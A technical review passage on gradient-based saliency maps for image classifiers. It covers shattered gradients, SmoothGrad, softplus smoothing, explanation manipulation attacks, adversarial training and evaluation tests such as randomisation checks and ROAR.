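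In a residual network the correlation decays more slowly, because the skip connection around each layer is active for every input. The skip connection adds 1 to both the variance and the covariance of the gradient, while the layer's ReLUs add 1 to the variance and 1/2 to the covariance. Each layer therefore multiplies the correlation by $(3/2)/2 = 3/4$. Batch normalisation slows the decay much further, especially if a small factor $\beta$ scales down what each layer adds.

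| Network | Correlation after $L$ layers | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1/2^L$ | about $10^{-30}$ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | $(3/4)^L$ | about $3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Residual, batch normalisation | roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ | 0.7 for $\beta = 0.1$; 0.1 for $\beta = 1$ |

(The last rate is approximate. It would give 1 for $\beta = 0.1$, where the full calculation gives 0.7.)

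Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared the input gradients of 256 images in plain and residual networks of 2 to 50 layers, all with batch normalisation. Groups of images with similar gradients were visible in both kinds of network at two layers. At 50 layers, the groups had disappeared in the plain network but remained in the residual one.

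These results are for untrained networks, and the researchers expect shattering to decrease during training. The assumption about shared units held, on average, only with batch normalisation. Without it, more and more units in deep layers were active either for all inputs or for none. Two almost identical photographs also share more active units than assumed, so their gradients should be more alike than the formulas imply.

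Shattering is erratic change in the gradient between similar inputs, and grain is erratic change between neighbouring pixels in one map. The two are related in a convolutional network. If shifting an image by one pixel leaves its score unchanged, the gradient map shifts with the image, so a pixel's derivative in the original equals its neighbour's derivative in the shifted copy. If the gradient at a given pixel changes erratically between the two images, it must also change erratically from pixel to pixel within the original map. In real networks, the score is only approximately unchanged by such a shift, so shattering is a plausible cause of grain but not a complete account of it.

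### SmoothGrad

The gradients of trained networks also fluctuate over tiny distances. Smilkov and colleagues added very faint noise to a photograph and followed the derivatives of one pixel along the straight line between the two versions. The images looked identical and the network classified all of them correctly, but the derivatives changed considerably, even compared with the largest derivative in the map. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore averages the gradient maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

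$$\hat{G}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} G(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches the exact gradient of a different function. The average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S(x + \epsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[S(x + \epsilon)\big]$$

so SmoothGrad differentiates a smoothed score, the average score of all noisy versions of $x$. The smoothing is over similar images, not over neighbouring pixels.

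In the two-unit network of the earlier sections, the gradient jumps from $(1, 3)$ at $(1.01, 0.99)$ to $(2, 2)$ at $(0.99, 1.01)$ because one unit switches off between the two points. When SmoothGrad adds noise of standard deviation 0.1, that unit is active in about 56% of the noisy copies of the first point and 44% of those of the second. The averaged gradients are $(1.44, 2.56)$ and $(1.56, 2.44)$, so the jump almost disappears.

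On photographs, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies improved them little. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found the averaged maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth.

Each gradient that SmoothGrad averages is exact for its own noisy copy of the image, and averaging removes whatever changes quickly from copy to copy, whether or not the network uses it. If a score depended on the precise brightness of one pixel, SmoothGrad would hide that too. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the noise in the gradient cancels out in the average while the main signal remains, but this would be a good explanation only if each gradient were a noisy measurement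 of one true map. SmoothGrad's success shows that much of a plain gradient map holds only for a tiny neighbourhood of the image. Smilkov and colleagues leave open whether the grain faithfully describes the network, and add that random noise may simply affect some textures more than others.

SmoothGrad can also introduce grain. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for example to values brighter than white, and that the average includes the gradients at these invalid images.

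### Sharp transitions and high frequencies

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, attribute the graininess of gradient maps to the bend in the ReLU. A function can be written as a sum of waves, and differentiation multiplies the amplitude of each wave by its frequency $\omega$, since the derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega \cos(\omega x)$. A function with a sharp bend needs more high-frequency waves than a smooth one, and differentiation amplifies those waves most.

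These frequencies describe how the score varies as pixel values change, while grain is high-frequency variation across the picture. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two through the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Brightness usually changes gradually across a photograph, so moving from one pixel to the next changes the pixel value only slightly. Where that small change crosses a sharp transition of the network, the gradient map changes abruptly. Their proof approximates the network near one such transition and relies on a theory of very wide networks, so much of the support for this explanation comes from the experiments.

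For these experiments they replaced the ReLU by softplus,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

which rounds off the bend. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the scaling factor in residual networks.) The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the function comes to a ReLU. They measured grain by the expected frequency, the average spatial frequency in a gradient map weighted by the power at each frequency. On clothing images, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, a small set of photographs, it rose with $\beta$ in networks that otherwise had the same design. The next table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

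| Network | Data | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional, ReLU | Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| Plain convolutional, softplus ($\beta = 0.9$) | Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 |

Changing the activation function reduced the grain more than SmoothGrad did. The theory fits transformers less well. In vision transformers trained on Imagenette, the ReLU version had a slightly lower expected frequency (0.239) than the smooth GELU version (0.248).

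Of the other design choices, batch normalisation strongly increased the high frequencies, while depth and skip connections (the direct connections of residual networks) had little effect. The findings on depth and skip connections seem to conflict with the theory of shattered gradients, and Mehrpanah and colleagues leave the conflict over skip connections unresolved. The conflict may arise partly because they measured patterns across pixels after training, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues compared different inputs before training. Mehrpanah and colleagues also report that noise in the training images hardly affected the spectrum, although Smilkov and colleagues had found that it made maps look cleaner.

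Smoothing after training has a price, because the map then describes the smoothed function $\tilde{f}$ and not the network $f$. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the total squared difference between the two gradients over the data,

$$\int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde{f}(x)\|^2\, dx$$

They can't calculate it directly for most methods because the smoothed function is only implicit, so they use the change in expected frequency instead. For SmoothGrad, the change was 0.104 on the plain ReLU network and 0.005 on the softplus network. This change is a weak measure of faithfulness because moving a map ten pixels to the left would barely alter its expected frequency, even though the map would then mark the wrong pixels.

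Training with softplus from the start avoids the gap, because the plain gradient is then exact for the network in use. But when trained until learning levelled off, the smoother networks had lower validation accuracy. In the main comparison, training stopped when each network reached the same accuracy, only 60% on Imagenette, so it remains uncertain how large the benefit would be at the accuracy users expect.

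### Curvature and manipulated maps

Sharp transitions also allow someone to change a map deliberately. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for a tiny change to an image that gives it a chosen map $h^t$ while the network's output stays nearly the same. If $h$ is the saliency map and $g$ the output, they looked for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

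$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. Gradient descent on this expression needs the derivative of the gradient map, which is zero inside every linear region of a ReLU network. They therefore used softplus during the search and tested the finished image on the original ReLU network.

The researchers tested six methods, including gradient and gradient×input, on the network VGG-16. For each method, they altered 100 photographs to make each one's map resemble that of another photograph. In their example, an altered photograph of a dog looks unchanged but has the map of a cat photograph. All predicted classes stayed the same, the typical change in output was around 0.001, and the new maps closely resembled their targets. The attack also worked on three other networks.

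The explanation is geometric. The images with the same class score as $x$ form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If a short step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved there. For the gradient scaled to length one, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that in a softplus network

$$\|h(p) - h(q)\| \le \beta\, C\, d(p, q)$$

where $d(p, q)$ is the distance between two images along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. (The proof requires that the gradient doesn't come too close to zero.) For a ReLU network $\beta$ is infinite and the bound says nothing, because the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. A second weakness is that the distance along a curved surface can be much longer than the direct distance between two similar images.

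Their remedy keeps the trained weights but replaces the ReLUs with softplus, with $\beta$ around 1, when computing the map. This restored the original maps of manipulated images and made new attacks harder when the attacker knew about the smoothing. For a network with a single ReLU, they prove the replacement is equivalent to SmoothGrad with nearly Gaussian noise. In deeper networks, the two methods only gave similar-looking maps. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50.

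The manipulated map is still the correct gradient at the altered image. The attack refutes the idea that a gradient map shows why the network makes the same prediction for all images that look alike. The softplus map is more stable, but like SmoothGrad, it describes a different function from the network that made the prediction.

### A shift that the softmax cancels

The class scores themselves allow a manipulation that leaves every prediction exactly the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to all the scores. The probabilities become

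$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

so they don't change for any input. But the gradient of every class score changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any function.

For example, suppose a network with two classes has scores $S_1 = x_1$ and $S_2 = -x_1$. The gradient map of the first class is $(1, 0)$. Adding $10x_2$ to both scores changes this map to $(1, 10)$, although the probabilities still don't depend on the second feature. Gradient×input also changes, from $(x_1, 0)$ to $(x_1, 10x_2)$.

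Differences between class scores do escape this problem. The function $g$ cancels in $(S_c + g) - (S_k + g)$, and the difference is fixed by the probabilities:

$$S_c - S_k = \ln\frac{P_c}{P_k}$$

In the example, the gradient of $S_1 - S_2$ is $(2, 0)$ before and after the shift. The gradient of a probability, or of its logarithm, is also unaffected, since

$$\nabla \ln P_c = \sum_k P_k\, \nabla (S_c - S_k)$$

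However, this gradient approaches zero as the network becomes certain of class $c$, while the gradient of a difference between two class scores need not. Using a difference requires choosing a second class, and the map then shows why the network favours the first class over the second.

The gradients of differences between class scores can still be manipulated in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a small, high-frequency wave $\varepsilon \sin(m x_i)$ to the training loss. Adding this wave to one class score would change that score, and its difference from any other score, by at most $\varepsilon$, but would change their derivatives by up to $\varepsilon m$. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) describes a third possibility. Real images fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and a function whose values are fixed on this surface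 can still have any derivatives at right angles to it. Two networks can therefore agree on every real image and still have different gradients, even for differences between scores. For example, if two features are always equal in the data, the linear models $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1$ give the same outputs on that data but have different gradients.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid gradients of class scores. This advice seems too broad, because the softmax result shows only that a common function $g$ *could* dominate the scores, not that ordinary training produces such a function. Still, the possibility is a strong reason to compare a score's map with the map of a score difference, which takes little effort.

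### The implicit density hypothesis

If the gradients of class scores can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that in practice they often show some of the object's structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also contain a model of what images of each class look like. They interpret the scores as a joint probability density of images and classes:

$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total 1. Dividing by the sum over classes gives back the softmax. Within class $c$, the density of $x$ is proportional to $e^{S_c(x)}$, so the gradient of its logarithm is exactly $\nabla S_c(x)$. A positive derivative then means that brightening the pixel would make the image more typical of the class. Adding $g$ to all scores changes how common an image is in this model but not how the classes compare.

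Their hypothesis is that gradient maps have structure because this implicit density resembles the true distribution of images. To test it, they trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes, and added a penalty called score matching:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 S_c(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla S_c(x)\|^2\Big]$$

Minimising the score-matching objective brings the implicit density closer to the data. The second term keeps the gradient small at the training images, and the first makes the score curve downwards around them, as a density does near a peak. For comparison, the researchers trained one network to make the first term large ("anti-score-matching") and another with a penalty only on the size of the gradient. They then generated images by starting from random inputs and changing them to raise a class score, and tested whether a separate classifier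 recognised the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. Those of the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty resembled the objects most, and those of the network trained with anti-score-matching were the noisiest. Srinivas and Fleuret also tested how well the maps from all four networks identified pixels that were unimportant to the *ordinary* network. They replaced the pixels with the smallest derivatives in each map by the image's mean value and measured the ordinary network's remaining accuracy. It stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen with the maps of the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks than with its own.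 This fits the idea that such maps partly describe the images, since they were useful for a network that had not produced them.

The experiments support the claim that a better density model goes with more structured maps, but smoothness alone could explain the result. Score matching also limits the gradient, and the gradient penalty produced the most recognisable images without any explicit density objective. The ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, which counts against the claim that its maps have structure because its density resembles that of the data. Srinivas and Fleuret say they can't yet explain why ordinary training would produce such a resemblance.

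### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes gradient maps more visibly than most other choices. In the usual version, an attacker may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the attacker lowers the class score most by moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its derivative. The score then falls by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |G_i(x)| = \varepsilon\, \|G(x)\|_1$$

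Training against this attack therefore penalises the sum of the absolute derivatives, the $\ell_1$ norm, which favours a few large derivatives over many small ones. Suppose a linear model has to output a signal $s$ from two features, one equal to $s$ and the other to $0.5s$. Ridge regression favours the weights $(0.8, 0.4)$ over $(1, 0)$ because their squares sum to 0.8 rather than 1. Their absolute values sum to 1.2, however, so the $\ell_1$ penalty favours $(1, 0)$ and the second feature disappears from the gradient map.

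Earlier theory explained sparse maps only for linear classifiers. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend it to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Their training objective adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for how much an attack can move the output in the wrong direction, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. They let the number of training examples and hidden units grow while the attack size and the weight decay shrink to zero at suitable rates. The best networks then approach (along a subsequence) a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. If several classifiers share this loss, the limit is one that minimises

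$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, \mu(x)\, dx + \alpha\, [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the density of the data and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack size. The term $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty needed to represent $f$ with a network of this kind and unlimited width. Among equally accurate classifiers, adversarial training therefore selects one whose derivatives have a small average absolute value.

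The theorem's objective matches standard adversarial training only for particular loss functions, and the proof requires weight decay and attack size to shrink at the same rate. The theorem also assumes that training finds a network very close to the best one, and that the data have a positive density throughout the input space, which isn't true of real photographs. It doesn't determine how many derivatives will be zero. Lunk and colleagues expect that the result can be extended to more classes and to deep residual networks, but they haven't proved it.

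Their measurements suggest that the effect occurs in deep networks too. They compared ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, trained with attacks of different sizes. Stronger attacks gave a smaller sum of absolute derivatives and a larger share of derivatives near zero. Even weak attacks, which hardly affected accuracy, had a clear effect. A map that is only fainter would also have more derivatives below a fixed threshold, but a measure of sparsity that ignores overall scale showed the same trend. This measure did not rise when they limited the attack by its Euclidean length instead of the change per pixel. That is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because training with the Euclidean attack penalises the length of the gradient, which doesn't favour sparse maps in the same way.

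Sparsity alone doesn't explain why the remaining derivatives tend to lie on the object. One likely reason is that adversarial training penalizes the use of suppressors. In the two-sensor example, the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly, but an attacker can move its output by $2\varepsilon$. The less accurate model $0.5x_1$ moves by only $0.5\varepsilon$ and becomes the better choice once $\varepsilon$ is large enough, so $x_2$, the sensor without any signal, drops out of the map. Background pixels that only cancel noise could drop out of maps for photographs in the same way. Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training also removed feature leakage in their experiments. As a third explanation, Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training improves the implicit density much as score matching does, but they don't test this.

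## Tests on networks trained on real images

Photographs contain no planted features, so researchers test for properties that a good map should have. They check whether the map marks the object named by the class label, whether it changes when the network loses what it has learned, and whether accuracy falls when they delete the pixels it ranks highest. Each test rests on an assumption about how a good map behaves, and most disputes are about these assumptions.

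### Finding the object

In the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a program had to name the object in each photograph and draw a box around it. It had five guesses, and an image counted as an error if no guess had both the right class and a sufficiently accurate box. Simonyan and colleagues entered a network that had learned from class labels alone and obtained the boxes from its absolute gradient maps. For each of the five highest-scoring classes, they proceeded as follows:

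1. Treat the 5% of pixels with the largest derivatives as samples of the object and the 30% with the smallest as samples of the background.
2. Fit a model of the typical colours to each group.
3. Use the two colour models to assign every pixel to the object or the background, with a segmentation algorithm called GraphCut.
4. Keep the largest connected patch of object pixels and draw a box around it.

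The localization error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on boxes. The same team's entry from the previous year, also trained with full supervision, had an error of 50.0%. The network's five guesses missed the correct class in 17.7% of the validation images, so even perfect boxes would have left an error of about that size. If the rate was similar on the test images, the box was good enough in about two thirds of the images where one of the five guesses was correct. The team did not enter gradient×input.

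This is decent evidence that large derivatives tend to lie on the object, but much weaker evidence that the map describes the network. The colour step also helps determine the box. Simonyan and colleagues added it because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object. If the largest derivatives cover one patch of a boat's hull, the colour models can extend the patch to the whole boat, giving the same box as a map that covered the whole boat. Simonyan and colleagues report no result for the same procedure with a fixed central patch in place of the map, so it is unclear how many of the boxes could have been found without the map.

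A network can also classify boats by the water around them. A correct map would then mark the water and fail the test, while an edge filter that ignores the network could mark the hull and pass. A localisation score therefore depends on both the map and what the network has learned, without separating the two.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight image networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its highest pixel lies in the box around the object. Even a random pixel scores a hit in about 61% of the images, because the objects are large and mostly central. Their stricter score is the share of the map's total that lies inside the exact outline. A random map gets 0.18, the average share of the image that the object covers.

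| Network | Hits, gradient | Hits, gradient×input | Share on object, gradient | Share on object, gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Swin-B (transformer with local windows) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| PVT-v2 (transformer) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S (transformer) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
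| MobileViT-v2 (hybrid) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

On four of the transformers, the highest-valued pixel of either map was hardly more likely than a random pixel to lie in the box, and on MaxViT-S it was less likely. The maps as a whole did better than chance on every network. On ResNet-50, the object covers 18% of the average image and contains 44% of the map's total.

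Multiplying the gradient by the input changed the share on the object by at most 0.03. The comparison used the absolute values of both maps. Because the networks take standardised colours, the implied baseline of gradient×input is an average colour rather than black. SmoothGrad had significantly more hits than either map across the eight networks. No method put more than 60% of its total on the object.

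### Random weights and random labels

A map that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down until the whole network was random. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images.

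They used Inception V3 on ImageNet photographs, where the cumulative version took 17 steps, and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the maps before and after with four scores:

- the rank correlation of the signed values;
- the rank correlation of the absolute values;
- SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look locally;
- the correlation between the local edge directions in the two maps (HOG).

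As a calibration, maps of 50 photographs were compared with pure noise. All four scores were within 0.003 of zero for both the gradient and gradient×input, so a clearly positive score means two maps have something in common.

The gradient map changed substantially in both experiments and passed. For gradient×input, the result depended on the similarity score used. On Inception V3, its signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, following the same curve as the gradient's. But the maps stayed similar when compared by absolute values, SSIM or edge directions, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. Shuffling the labels had much the same effect. Many signs in the gradient×input map changed, but the digit remained easy to see, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a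 map for a legitimate explanation.

Guided backpropagation, which also sets negative derivatives to zero on the way back through each ReLU, was one of the methods that failed outright. For an X-ray of a hand, its maps from a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

### Why the outline survives

Gradient×input keeps the outline because one of its two factors is the image. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is black, with a value of zero, and all the others are equally bright. Multiply this image by two unrelated random gradients. In both products, the black pixels tie for the lowest absolute value, and the bright pixels have unrelated ranks above them. For a large image, the rank correlation of the absolute values is then

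$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1 - p)^2}$$

With $p = 0.8$, roughly right for a handwritten digit, the correlation of the absolute values is 0.98, even though the gradients are unrelated. The correlation of the signed values is zero, because a bright pixel is equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs in the two products. Signed and absolute scores differed in the same way in the experiment. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied ImageNet photographs by random vectors and found that the image dominated the product.

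A black pixel coded as zero contributes nothing to a linear model's score, even if the weights are random, so the visible outline is not an error in the map. The test shows that a recognisable bird in the map is not evidence that the network has recognised the bird, though viewers often read it that way. The signs of the map's values do distinguish the trained network from the random one, so displaying only absolute values removes the part of the map that passed the test.

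The gradient map, too, can contain an outline without training. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one random 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's derivative is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In an evenly bright area, the units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same derivative. The derivative changes only where the brightness does, so the map shows edges. The gradient's pass in the main experiments therefore means that training altered the map, but not that everything visible in it comes from training.

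### Criticism of the randomisation tests

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient.

This 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods notes that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. An extreme case is a method that uses the network's weights only to seed a random number generator and displays the resulting noise. Its map changes completely whenever the weights change, so it passes more clearly than any real method.

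Conversely, a reasonable map may be unable to change much in these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the tasks confound the results. Based on experiments with simple tasks built for the paper, it concludes that some of the reported failures may be artefacts of the original tasks rather than faults of the methods. In the handwritten digits, for example, only the strokes distinguish one image from another. A network trained on true labels and one that has memorised shuffled labels must both respond to the strokes, so correct maps for the two networks could look alike.

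*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) takes aim at the order in which the layers become random. If only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still have their trained weights, and part of the gradient map should survive. Let $J_i$ be the list of derivatives of the lower layers' outputs with respect to pixel $i$, and let $r$ be the derivative of the class score with respect to those outputs. By the chain rule,

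$$G_i = J_i \cdot r$$

If the random upper layers make the entries of $r$ independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $G_i$ has a random sign but a typical size of $\sigma \|J_i\|$. A pixel that strongly affects the lower layers therefore tends to have a large derivative both before and after randomization. This is why the absolute gradient map keeps some of its structure, which comes from trained weights.

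Measurements on VGG16 fit this account. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) replaced the weights of the last three fully connected layers with Gaussian noise and compared the new maps with the originals using three similarity measures. The saliency map scored 0.188, 0.416 and 0.353, so it changed a great deal but still resembled the original somewhat. The paper uses this test only as a complementary check because of its known shortcomings. That seems right, because a map that doesn't change can't describe what the network has learned, but among maps that do change, lower similarity doesn't mean a better map.

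One newer version of the test, from Hedström and colleagues (2024), averages the results over noisy copies of each input to make them more stable, according to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025). This matters for gradient maps because noise too small to see can change them.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reinitialises ten randomly chosen layers instead of working from the top layer down. It measures the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after, so a map whose signs all flip counts as unchanged. A second test shuffles the image's pixels, which should change the map. Gradient×input would pass this test almost automatically, because one of its factors is the shuffled image.

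### Removing pixels and retraining

The third kind of test measures whether the highest-ranked pixels carry information that a network needs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", which deletes these pixels and trains a new network on the altered images. The retraining is meant to keep the unfamiliar look of the altered images from distorting the result. DiffROAR extends this procedure.

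"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" ranked the pixels of every training and test image with a trained ResNet-50, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trained five new networks from scratch at each level. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. Without retraining, however, even a random ranking makes accuracy collapse. When 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced at random, the original network was right only 0.5% of the time, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, against 76.68% on complete images.

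The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy means a better ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image before averaging them.

| Data | Complete images | Random ranking | Edge filter | Gradient | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.68 | 63.53 | 65.94 | 66.75 | 11.09 |
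| Food 101 (dishes) | 84.54 | 68.37 | 69.58 | 78.36 | 8.34 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 66.65 | 38.12 | 44.33 | 56.08 | 12.40 |

The gradient did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets, and by 18 points on the birds. But this ranking used signed values, so the procedure first removed the pixels with the largest positive derivatives, and the last 10% left were those with the most negative ones. If the derivatives are spread evenly around zero, these remaining pixels are all among the 20% with the largest absolute values. The procedure would then have kept many of the pixels that the absolute gradient map marks as most important.

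A second experiment supports this explanation. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the 10% of pixels with the highest signed values, new networks reached 67.63% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the 66.75% for the most negative 10%. Both figures are above the 63.60% for a random 10%. Squaring the gradients first gives the same ranking as taking their absolute values, and that ranking slightly outperformed the random one.

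The study did not test gradient×input. The closest method it tested is integrated gradients with a black baseline, whose signed form also did worse than random, with 68.20% on ImageNet. That result can't be applied to gradient×input, because the two methods differ greatly in ordinary networks with biases.

### What retraining measures

Like DiffROAR, ROAR depends on the new network learning the same features as the one that produced the map. Suppose two features are always equal and the original network uses only the first. Its gradient map is $(1, 0)$, which is correct. But when the first feature is removed, a new network can learn from the second and lose no accuracy, so ROAR gives the correct map no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model differs from the original, and that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is removed. They argue that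 a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed features were informative to the original network. But a new network could also have depended on features that the original ignored, which weakens this inference.

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the ROAR paper remarked that the goal of an importance estimate is unclear in the first place. ROAR adopts one definition, that pixels are important if a retrained classifier can't make up for their removal. This definition is more about the data and the type of network than about the particular network being explained.

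A test by Hooker and colleagues on artificial data shows why ROAR retrains the model after removing features. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information, and they deliberately ranked these last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the first features removed were useless, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

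Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so a new network can recover much of what a scattered deletion removes. It can recover less when the deletion covers one solid area, because the neighbours are gone too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a later variant, ROAD, have a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the plain gradient removed pixels spread widely over the image. Part of SmoothGrad-Squared's large advantage in the table may therefore come from the shape of the deleted area.

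### Removal and stability in newer networks

Nishankar and colleagues tested removal without retraining on the same eight networks as above. For one score, they altered random sets of 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and correlated the sum of the map's values over each set with the change in output. The average correlations ranged from −0.027 to 0.048 for the gradient and from −0.037 to 0.058 for gradient×input, and the differences among all the methods were not significant ($p = 0.57$).

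With 20 sets per image, the score is unlikely to detect a weak relation in a single image. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and Nishankar and colleagues found a similar spread between images, 0.22 to 0.25. They limit their conclusion to this standard configuration.

Their other removal score measures how well the map agrees with the changes in output from altering 448 values at a time. The next table also gives their instability measure, which is higher the more a map changes when the input changes slightly.

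| Network | Agreement with removal, gradient | Agreement with removal, gradient×input | Instability, gradient | Instability, gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.138 | −0.001 | 0.770 | 0.905 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.050 | −0.083 | 2.692 | 3.291 |
| Swin-B | 0.159 | 0.053 | 1.240 | 1.390 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.228 | 0.138 | 0.892 | 1.035 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.307 | 0.086 | 1.123 | 1.324 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.804 | 0.917 |
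| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.114 | 0.002 | 0.787 | 0.955 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.156 | 0.073 | 0.930 | 1.061 |

The gradient did better than gradient×input on both scores for all eight networks, although its lead on the removal score was negligible for MobileViT-v2. Both maps were much less stable than SmoothGrad, which had an instability of 0.242 on ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues consider the removal score inconclusive across all methods because the overall differences were just short of significance after correction ($p = 0.055$).

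The comparison is also unfair to gradient×input because it uses absolute values. A contribution of −2 predicts that removing the pixel will raise the output. Taking the absolute value turns this into a prediction that the output will fall. The plain gradient doesn't directly predict the effect of removing a pixel, so it loses less when its signs are dropped. A fair test would keep the signs of gradient×input and replace each removed pixel with zero, the baseline that the method implies.

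Such choices affect removal tests in general. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists decisions that affect the results, including the size of the removed areas, the replacement values and whether to use the predicted or the true class. The networks in the comparison also have at most about 88 million parameters, so the figures may not hold for much larger image models.
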